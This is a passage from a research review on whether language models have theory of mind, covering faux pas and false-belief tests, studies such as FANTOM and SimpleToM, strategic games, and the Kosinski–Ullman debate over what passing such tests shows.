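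Many wrong answers were correct answers to a shorter version of the question, including 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's on questions with four layers of perspective. Across all such errors, the paragraph behind the shorter version usually mattered most to the answer, and the paragraph the model needed hardly mattered. The models had looked up the wrong person's perspective or stopped before reaching the last one, rather than guessing at random.

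### How close does this come to faux pas and hints?

None of these experiments used a faux pas or a hint. Li, Shi and Deng (2026) come closer in *CoSToM*, because they looked for desires and intentions as well as beliefs. They gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B dialogues in which people negotiate over food, water and firewood or try to persuade each other. They then copied the activations from one layer into a second copy of the model and asked that copy what each speaker wanted, believed or intended.

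The second copy usually did best with activations from the earliest layers, and Li and colleagues conclude that models encode mental states mainly in those layers. A simpler explanation is that early activations are still close to the original words, so the second copy could recover the dialogue from them and infer the mental states itself. Even then, it was right about desires in the negotiations only around 35% to 40% of the time.

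Faux pas stories also require a different kind of inference. In most of the belief stories, the text states what the character saw, and the model infers the belief from that. In the curtains story, the reader has to work backwards from Lisa's remark to what she must not have known. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks similarly requires the model to infer a belief from a character's action. They report that GPT-4 answered 98% of false-belief questions correctly when the story stated what the character had seen, but only 53%, close to guessing between two options, when it had to infer the belief from an action.

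The evidence from inside the model for a shared mechanism is also weaker for backward stories. When Zhu and colleagues applied the direction they had found in forward stories to backward ones, Mistral's score on false beliefs rose from 22% to 38%, but its score on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%. It got both versions of a story right 22% of the time, up from 16%.

Activation patching could help settle the dispute over LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect faux pas score, because anyone can download the model. Researchers could save its activations from the story in which Sophie insults Jeremy's car without knowing whose it is, and copy them into the version in which she only mentions her alarm clock. They could then do the same with activations from a version in which she insults the car to Jeremy's face, knowing it is his. If both swaps pushed the answer equally far towards "didn't know", LLaMA2 would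 be responding to the insult rather than to what Sophie knew.

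## Do models take the other person's perspective in conversation?

In almost every test so far, the model reads about an interaction instead of taking part in it. After the story about Lisa and Jill's curtains, for example, a tester asks it directly what Lisa knew. In a real conversation, a guest in Jill's bedroom has to think of that question herself before she mentions the curtains, and then adjust what she says based on the answer.

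Models have often failed to use inferences that they can state when asked. GPT-5 now does as well as people, or better, in two simple games that reward anticipating an opponent. But it is still much better at recognising that a character lacks some information than at predicting what the character will do. None of the studies behind these findings tested tact directly.

### Predicting what someone will do, and acting on it

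In *Position*, a paper arguing that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) introduced two terms for this gap. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict other people's actions and the beliefs and wishes behind them. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's behaviour to other people. Testers usually assume that a person who can do the first will also do the second, but Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming this of a language model.

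The researchers had each model play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that played the same move 100 times in a row and, separately, predict the opponent's moves. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss -1. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many fewer points per round a player earned than the best possible play would have. Against an opponent that always plays rock, always playing paper has a regret of 0, and choosing at random has a regret of about 1.

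Llama 2 70B correctly predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been 0.05. Its actual regret was 0.97, about the same as random play. Mixtral played best of the language models in this first experiment, with a regret of 0.54.

These are old models, and the game requires very little insight into minds. A simple program that learned by trial and error which of its own moves worked best beat all the models, with a regret of 0.08. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define the ability by what a player does and don't require the player to represent anyone's beliefs. Functional theory of mind, as they define it, is therefore partly different from the ability psychologists test, and a player could have it without taking anyone's perspective.

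*DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction to dialogue, with separate questions about what has happened in a conversation and where it will go next. But forecasting someone else's conversation is still prediction, and a model that does it well could respond poorly in its own conversations.

### Conversations in which someone misses something

*FANTOM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test, moved the false-belief story into conversation without making the model a participant. It uses 256 conversations, written by a language model and checked by people, in which speakers come and go. In one, Kailey goes to get a coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The questions include what breed Kailey would think the dog is, who could name the breed, and whether each person knows it.

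All the questions depend on who heard what, so a model that understands this should get all of them right. Kim and colleagues therefore gave credit for a set of questions only if every answer in it was right. Graduate students in computer science got 28 of 32 sets fully right, or 87.5%. GPT-4 scored 26.6% in June 2023 when told to think step by step, and 14.8% in October under the same version name. These scores are for short extracts containing the part that someone missed, and models did worse when they had to find that part in the whole conversation.

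Models were better at choosing between two descriptions of Kailey's belief than at listing everyone who knew the breed. In their lists, they more often included someone who had missed the information than left out someone who had heard it. Telling them to reason first reduced wrong inclusions but, for most models, increased wrong omissions. This resembles the later result for o3-mini, which was more likely to answer that a character did not know after reasoning for longer.

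Some models released in 2024 and early 2025 did better on full sets. According to scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint, o1-preview got 44.4% of the sets right, DeepSeek R1 37.9% and GPT-4o 11.1%. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini got 1.9%, although it scored 97.2% on BigToM, a test with short stories about a single character. The percentages suggest that each score is based on only a few dozen sets, and the questions may differ from the ones people answered in 2023.

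*OSCToM* (2026) reports a much higher figure, 76.0%, for its own eight-billion-parameter model. It describes this as plain accuracy, which may not require answering every question in a set correctly. It also reports an impossible lead of 378 percentage points over an earlier system, so its figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Does a model use what it knows about a character?

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, compared recognising what someone knows with using that knowledge. Their 1,147 stories have two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

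- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would score about 50% on each question.

| Model | Aware? | What will she do? | Reasonable? |
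|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that the character was unaware, but in more than a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she knew. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions.

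One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. In the test story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. The question is whether the neighbour will offer to help or keep away and call animal control. Told to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox was dangerous and that the neighbour would put safety first. Its reasoning left out the fact that the neighbour didn't know about the snake.

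When the prompt included the awareness question and the model's own answer to it, GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference to either model. The models could make the prediction when the prompt included the relevant fact, but they did not reliably use that fact without the reminder.

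The scores on the third question are harder to interpret because "Was that reasonable?" can mean reasonable given what Mary knew, or it can mean that paying for mouldy crisps is a good idea. A model that took it the second way would answer "no" without having misjudged what Mary knew. GPT-4o still got only 42.2% right with the reminder, as one would expect if it took the question the second way.

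The near-perfect awareness scores also call for caution because the character is unaware in every story. The right answer to the first question is always "no", so a model biased towards assuming that characters are unaware would get full marks on it. Stories in which Mary opens the can first would show whether the models were following what she could see.

The constant answers also complicate attempts to close the gap. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tried several methods on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama 3.1 8B recognised the character's unawareness 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing the model a related question with its answer raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the reasonableness score from 26.2% to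 14.0%.

Examples from other kinds of story raised GPT-oss-20B's score on the reasonableness question from 3.1% to 42.2%. The right answer to that question is always "reasonable", so the examples may only have taught the model to give that answer. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from better reasoning.

Gu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B got 54.6% right on reasonableness, about twice the score in the later study. The later study took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, which may partly explain the difference.

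All three questions about Mary still test literal theory of mind as Riemer and colleagues define it, because the model only predicts or judges what she does. The results show that a model can fail to use information it has about someone even when it does not have to act itself.

### Judging a remark and making one

In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) had models both judge and produce language in three tasks. One is a logic exercise, and the other two depend on what speakers can take for granted. For example, the question "How old is the current king of France?" wrongly assumes that France has a king, and a good reply points this out.

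The task on false assumptions came from German-language studies about politics. The model received a question or request that contained a false assumption. As a speaker, it had to reject the assumption in its reply. As a judge, it read a reply and decided whether it accepted the assumption, rejected it or left the matter unclear.

The word-choice task tested small words such as "the" and "a". People say "the sun" rather than "a sun" because everyone knows there is only one. The speaker chose between two words to complete a German sentence, and the judge decided whether a completed sentence was appropriate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each role. The results in the false-assumption columns come from the harder of two sets of prompts.

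| Model | False assumptions: judging | False assumptions: speaking | Word choice: judging | Word choice: speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 10 | 96 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 38 | 92 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | Not tested | Not tested | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 86 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 82 | 100 |

GPT-4o was clearly better as a judge than as a speaker on both false assumptions and word choice. It chose the right word in only 64% of the word-choice items that it judged correctly. But the two newest models chose the right word every time and were less accurate as judges, so language models don't always judge better than they speak. GPT-4o's gap on false assumptions also disappeared on the easier prompts, where it rejected the assumption in 84% of its replies and judged 78% of replies correctly.

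The judge had an advantage in the comparison on false assumptions, because the researchers told the judge what the false assumption was, while the speaker had to notice it. The faux pas test differs from a real conversation in the same way, because respondents learn from the offence question that there may be a tactless remark to find, while a speaker about to make one gets no warning.

Sieker and Zarrieß trace much of the difficulty with word choice to many models' tendency to write "a" whatever the context. These models did well when "a" was right but badly when the context called for "the", even though they could identify the mistake when shown it. A model can therefore seem sensitive to the listener when its habit happens to produce the right word.

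### Games against an opponent who adapts

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play an inspection game with 150 rounds. In each round, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the employee earns points by correctly anticipating the employer. Models and people always played the employee. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to what the player was likely to expect, so players could not rely on a habit.

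Three of the models played in two ways, either choosing directly or first predicting the employer's move. The table gives average points per round.

| Model | Choosing directly | Predicting first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested |

The 67 people's average score fell between GPT-5's and GPT-4.1's, which was the highest, and neither model differed significantly from them. GPT-5, a reasoning model, matched people without prompting, but GPT-4.1 did so only when told to predict its opponent first.

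This looks like the same effect as the SimpleToM reminder, with a model using an inference once something has made it state the inference. The other two models' results make that explanation less convincing. Both earned far more when they predicted first, but accurate prediction can't be the reason, because DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were significantly worse. Across all the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so predicting first may have helped partly by making the models harder for the algorithm to exploit.

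GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance, but it may not have had to act on its predictions. Sohail and colleagues write that the prediction "was then used to select the corresponding rational choice". If a program made that selection, the result shows that GPT-4.1 could predict the employer, but not whether it would have used the prediction.

The evidence for GPT-5 is stronger. In a second game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents that reasoned at three different levels of sophistication, and it scored higher than people did. Llama 2 had failed to beat an opponent that never changed its move.

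### How far does this bear on tact?

GPT-5's success in games is weak evidence that it would be tactful. A game gives the player a goal, a score and feedback after every round, and the player wins by outguessing someone. Jill's guest has one chance to be tactful, and if she insults the curtains, she may never find out that she hurt Jill, because Jill only changes the subject. The guest also has to care about Jill's feelings even though no one is scoring her on it.

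The work on shared assumptions is closer to faux pas tests, because many faux pas come from a mistake about what two people both know, as when Richard forgets who gave him the toy airplane. But saying "a sun" hurts nobody, and rejecting a false assumption can itself be tactless, so a model that corrects every mistake would do well on that task but might be tiring to talk to.

The faux pas test also gives the respondent information that a speaker may lack. The respondent has the whole story and works out what Lisa did not know. To avoid Lisa's mistake, a speaker has to consider what she might not know, or remember what someone told her earlier. If a user has never mentioned where her curtains came from, a model cannot work it out, but it can ask or choose its words with care. Answering the belief question correctly, explaining a white lie or writing a faux pas story does not show that a model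 can consider what it might not know or remember what a user has told it.

The taarof role-plays are more direct evidence because the model had to reply as a participant, and its replies could be polite and still wrong. Chat models are polite by default, which prevents many rude remarks whether or not the model has considered the listener. But politeness doesn't help when an ordinary, friendly remark is hurtful, as when a girl who arrived late offers a joke about sick people.

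Researchers could test this with two versions of a conversation. Early in one, the user mentions that she has just chosen her curtains with her mother, while in the other she says they came with the flat. Much later in both, she describes the room and asks what would make it look better. A model that calls the curtains dated in the same words both times has ignored what she said, and one that praises them both times is only flattering her. A tactful model would still answer honestly, but would word its criticism differently for the user who chose them. If it did so only after a reminder of where the curtains came from, it would have the same weakness that GPT-4o showed in the stories about Mary.

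## Does passing show perspective-taking or reliance on surface cues?

When a child passes the Sally-Anne test, psychologists usually conclude that the child can work out what Sally believes. Researchers disagree about whether the same conclusion follows when a language model passes. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. The model gives the right answers, both on the original test and on fair variations of it.
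2. People who give the right answers do so by working out what the characters know, want or feel.
3. If people need that ability to pass, a model needs it too.
4. Anything that can work out what others know, want or feel has a theory of mind, whatever process it uses.

Kosinski defends this line of argument, though he leaves the conclusion open. Ullman, and Shapira and colleagues, argue that the models of 2023 could not handle fair variations. They also doubt, as do Pang and colleagues, that a test made for people measures the same thing in a model. Strachan and colleagues, like Hu, Sosa and Ullman, focus more on the process behind the answers. Some psychologists question the tests even for people.

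### Kosinski's case for judging by behaviour

Written language often describes people whose beliefs differ. To understand "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to recognize that Akasha may not be happy and that Floriane may not think Akasha is. Kosinski argues that a model trained to predict such text would do better if it could track beliefs, so the ability might emerge in training without anyone designing it.

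Kosinski considers two other explanations for GPT-4's success on his 40 tasks. One is that the model remembered answers to similar stories, but he argues that it would still have needed something like theory of mind to adapt them to the true-belief controls and the reversed versions. The other is that it relied on patterns of wording, but in his view those patterns would have had to produce the right answers across eight versions of each story. GPT-4 also mentioned false beliefs unprompted. When asked only to complete a sentence about what Sam sees in the popcorn bag, it added that she was surprised that the contents did not match the label.

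Kosinski also reports an almost perfect correlation (r = 0.98) between the models' scores on the container tasks and the moved-object tasks, and suggests that a single ability explains both. This is weak evidence because most of the 11 models solved no tasks, so the correlation depends on the few that solved some. Scores on almost any two tests on which better models score higher would also correlate strongly.

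Kosinski draws on the mathematician Alan Turing and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people can tell whether others think only by observing what they do. Turing added that people don't argue about this with each other, because "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks". Kosinski concludes that it makes little practical difference whether a machine has a theory of mind or only behaves as if it does. Either kind of machine could give good advice or manipulate people.

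The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room is a well-known objection to this view. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following instructions. The replies seem fluent to people outside, but the person inside doesn't understand them, and Searle concludes that a computer following instructions doesn't understand either. Kosinski thinks this is true of a single artificial neuron but not of a whole network. He imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a tiny room whose operator does exactly what the neuron did. No operator would understand Chinese, but he argues that the replica as a whole would. He concludes that theory of mind must appear somewhere between one such neuron and the full replica, and he leaves readers to decide whether language models have reached that point.

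The brain-replica argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a network of simple parts could never have a theory of mind, but it doesn't show that a network has one once it can solve false-belief tasks. The replica is convincing because it copies what happens inside the brain, whereas a model that passes the tests has matched only some of the answers. A fixed set of sentences to complete also gives a much narrower view of behaviour than Turing's test, an open-ended conversation in which a questioner could follow up anything suspicious.

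### Can a few failures outweigh many successes?

Ullman argues that an average score can hide the most informative result. Suppose a machine gets 100 small multiplications right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, but completely fails on 213 × 261. Its score is above 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised the small products and has no general method. Ullman draws the same conclusion about models from their failures on the altered stories.

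Kosinski objects that a model's failure on a few tasks doesn't show that it can't solve others, just as seeing some white swans doesn't show that there are no black ones. He adds that failures can have causes unrelated to the ability being tested, as when underprivileged children missed an intelligence-test question because they didn't know what a regatta was.

Weighing the number of successes against the number of failures makes sense if each solved task is a separate achievement. But if all the right answers come from one general ability, failing an easy case is evidence against that ability, however many other cases the model solves. Kosinski suggests that a single ability explains the scores, so Ullman's reasoning applies to his claim. The objection that there were too few examples also became much weaker after Shapira and colleagues extended the changes to the rest of Kosinski's stories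 and GPT-4 still failed many of them.

The multiplication analogy has a weakness too. A wrong answer to 213 × 261 is evidence of a missing method only if people who know the method would get it right, and they often make mistakes. People also failed two of Ullman's four changes to the moved-object story. One reviewer of the battery, in the file published by Nature Human Behaviour, was not persuaded by this defence. The reviewer wrote that human mistakes don't excuse a machine that fails a whole series of new multiplications, because people may go wrong in a different way. For example, a person might use the right method but forget to carry a digit.

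The same reviewer objected to the suggestion that the altered stories are unfair because they also test physical knowledge. The original story tests this too, since a reader has to realise that Sally can't see the marble from outside the room.

Kosinski had presented a choice between crediting models with theory of mind and re-examining the tests. Ullman avoided this choice by arguing that researchers can trust the tests for children and distrust them for models. He expected later models to pass his altered stories, but argued that it would still be reasonable to doubt that they had theory of mind, because people don't judge minds by behaviour alone. For example, it is rude to ignore a person who says "have a nice day", but not a recording triggered by a sensor. Children have also had far less input to learn from than language models, and are probably built differently.

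Ullman also recommends starting with a strong presumption that a model has no theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. This is sensible, but if no test score could overturn the presumption, sceptics need to say what evidence about a model's internal process would overturn it.

### Are tests for people valid for models?

Shapira and colleagues warn that passing these tests does not imply the same things about a model as it does about a person. The title of their paper refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from his questioners.

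Their results support the warning. They gave 15 models six tests. One test describes two triangles and a circle moving around a house and asks, for example, how the circle feels when a triangle bursts in. Flan-T5-xxl scored 96% on this test, but in the earlier faux pas study it passed only four of the ten faux pas stories. A model's high score on one theory-of-mind test is therefore a poor predictor of its score on another.

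The best models also did better on older tests. Shapira and colleagues suggest that researchers made later tests harder as models improved. Older tests have also had more time to appear in training text, and the reviewer of the battery noted that the Sally-Anne test works well for four-year-olds because they have not memorised 10,000 examples of it.

Writing new stories only partly solves the problem. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe "training away", in which a company updates a model on the items it failed. They compare this to a machine that answers multiplication problems from a lookup table and adds an entry whenever it gets one wrong. Its scores would rise, but it would still be unable to multiply. They recommend testing models that anyone can download, because a downloaded copy doesn't change after the test.

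### What animal research suggests

Researchers who study animals have faced a similar problem for decades. Morgan's Canon is the principle that they should explain behaviour by simpler mental processes where possible. In their 2025 letter about Kosinski's study, Pang and colleagues concede that the principle may lack justification, but warn against overlooking what learned associations can do, since even simple electronic circuits can learn them. Animal researchers therefore run many kinds of experiment, rule out one simple explanation after another, and look for converging evidence. Pang and colleagues want researchers to study language models in the same way.

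They think newer models probably improved suddenly because they were explicitly trained on theory-of-mind tasks or engineered to solve them. They suggest that such a model would attribute false beliefs to characters who have none, for example in a story with a transparent container. Their idea came from an experiment on whether chimpanzees can use their own experience to infer what a competitor can see.

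Ullman and Shapira's team had already found this error in models. But it is not a reliable sign of explicit training, because people with no training on false-belief tasks also failed the moved-object stories with transparent containers.

Pang and colleagues also propose stories that follow radically different patterns from published ones, which would be a stronger test than changing names and objects. Their argument that patterns in the training data could account for success if older models improved significantly without being modified is less convincing, because better prompts can also help a model use an ability it already has. For example, GPT-4o predicted characters' behaviour much better after a reminder of what the characters knew.

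Kosinski does not appear to have published a reply, but his paper had already addressed part of the argument. He accepts that models have seen stories about false beliefs and considers this central to his case, because children also seem to develop theory of mind partly through stories and conversation. If he is right, a model that learned from such stories could still have theory of mind. The test is whether it can apply what it learned to situations unlike those stories.

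### Two criteria for a valid test

Some of these doubts also apply when people take the tests. Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic tests in *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?* and concluded that most do not require the respondent to represent another person's mental state, and that some do not require representing any mental state.

This review provides two criteria for a valid test. The test must separate self from other, so that a respondent can't pass by reporting their own knowledge or feelings. It must also rule out simpler processes, such as learned association, that would produce the right answer without thinking about minds. The table applies both criteria to four questions from the tests in this report.

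| Question | Can people answer from their own point of view? | Simpler way to get the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look for the marble? | No, because they know it has moved | Name the place where she left it |
| What does the friend in the hot room want? | Yes, by thinking of what they would want | Associate heat with opening a window |
| How does Jill feel about the remark? | Yes, by imagining how they would feel | Associate insults with hurt feelings |
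| Did Lisa know the curtains were new? | No, because they know the curtains are new | Always answer "no" |

None of the four questions meets both criteria on its own. The questions about Sally and Lisa can meet both if the test includes control stories in which the simpler method gives the wrong answer. Published faux pas scores calculated without the control stories therefore have a serious problem.

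It is less clear what separating self from other means for a model than for a person because, as Strachan and colleagues note, a model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside. If it has none, it could reach the same right answer by doing less than a person must.

But a model still has to separate a character's belief from the facts in the story. Mistral-7B usually failed to do this in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the facts can interfere with a model's answer even if the model has no viewpoint.

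Psychologists also disagree about what failure on the false-belief task means. Ben-Yami, Ben-Yami and Ben-Yami, in *What does the so-called False Belief Task actually check?*, suggest that young children think the question is about what the character should do. A child who understood Sally's belief could then still answer "the box", because that is where she should look if she wants her marble.

### Same answers or same computation?

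Hu, Sosa and Ullman attribute much of the dispute to two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. When Lisa insults the curtains, people go from an action, her remark, to a mental state, not knowing that the curtains were new. A model might match people's conclusion, or it might also match the computation that led them to it. They distinguish three claims, each of which includes the one before:

- The model gives the same answers as people.
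- The model uses the same computation as people, whatever that is.
- That computation is like a theory. It includes a general account of how beliefs and wishes cause actions, and works backwards from an action to its likely causes.

Researchers often describe this working backwards with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that Lisa did not know:

odds after the remark = odds before the remark × (chance of the remark if she did not know ÷ chance of the remark if she knew)

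Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reader first thinks Lisa is equally likely to have known or not known that the curtains were new. The reader also guesses that one friend in five would make such a remark if she didn't know, but only one in fifty would if she did. The remark then makes the odds 10 to 1 (0.20 ÷ 0.02) that Lisa didn't know. If Lisa is often rude, and the chance of her making the remark if she knew is one in ten, the odds fall to 2 to 1. A model that only associated insults with ignorance would give the same odds in both cases.

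Hu, Sosa and Ullman use the mirror test to show why matching answers is not enough. In this test, a child with a red dot on their forehead looks in a mirror, and if they touch their forehead, they presumably recognise the reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but the test could still be a good one for children.

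Some researchers prefer tests designed around a particular computation. In AGENT, for example, a system might learn from scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes then show a character going through a hole in a barrier, so a system that had learned only about bridges would fail.

This approach is hard to apply because nobody knows exactly what computation people use. Hu, Sosa and Ullman mention two alternatives to the theory-like account: people may imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or they may read mental states more directly from visible features of behaviour. Requiring models to use the same computation as people may also be too strict. A pocket calculator doesn't multiply the way people do, but it can still multiply, because its method works for numbers it has never been given. It therefore seems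 fairer to require a general method than a human one.

Strachan and colleagues take a middle position. They write that models' behaviour is consistent with what people produce when they infer mental states, but that similar answers do not imply similar thinking. They also distinguish competence from performance. GPT-4 may be able to make these inferences, but its performance depends on whether it makes them without being prompted.

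One reviewer complained that the paper's first draft described models in overly human terms, while another thought the experiments "conclusively demonstrate theory of mind capabilities at human level". The final wording fairly describes the answers, but it fits several explanations of how GPT-4 produced them.

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial theory of mind in large language models*, compare the neural basis and development of theory of mind in people with the counterparts of each in models, and conclude that the internal processes are fundamentally different. But a different physical basis does not by itself imply a different computation.

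Keller and Eisenmann describe how the vision scientist David Marr separated the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A brain and a computer have different parts but could share a procedure. Evidence about a model's procedure has to come from inside the model. Experiments there have found a mechanism that tracks beliefs and also handles photographs and code.

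### Do people rely on cues and scripts too?

Relying on cues and scripts does not rule out theory of mind, because people rely on them too. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so people infer it from cues, such as what Lisa said and whether she was there when Jill bought the curtains. People also take shortcuts, as when most adults remember 7 × 8 instead of working it out, and Hu, Sosa and Ullman accept that people sometimes use lookup tables. Strachan and colleagues suggest that people who failed the altered stories may have stuck to a familiar script, as the models may have done.

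But some cues are evidence about a person's mind, while others are only evidence about how someone wrote the test. Lisa's insult is a real reason to think she didn't know the curtains were her friend's, so a model that learned to use it has learned part of what people know about each other. A model could also learn to always answer "no", because that is the right answer in every faux pas story, but this pattern in the test is not evidence of what Lisa knew.

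A more general sceptical view is that models stitch together familiar fragments of human writing. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* compares this to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a picture or story after seeing only a fragment of it. The comparison fits early models, which often changed voice and personality unpredictably. It fits current assistants less well because further training has made them more consistent. But consistency alone doesn't show that a model tracks what someone else knows.

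Stories are more informative when a familiar cue conflicts with what a character knows. In the text-message story about Lucy's juice, for example, the GPT models of 2023 followed the usual false-belief pattern, while people did not. Reasoning models have since passed a similar story. The faux pas test still needs an equivalent, in which the speaker knowingly insults something of the listener's.
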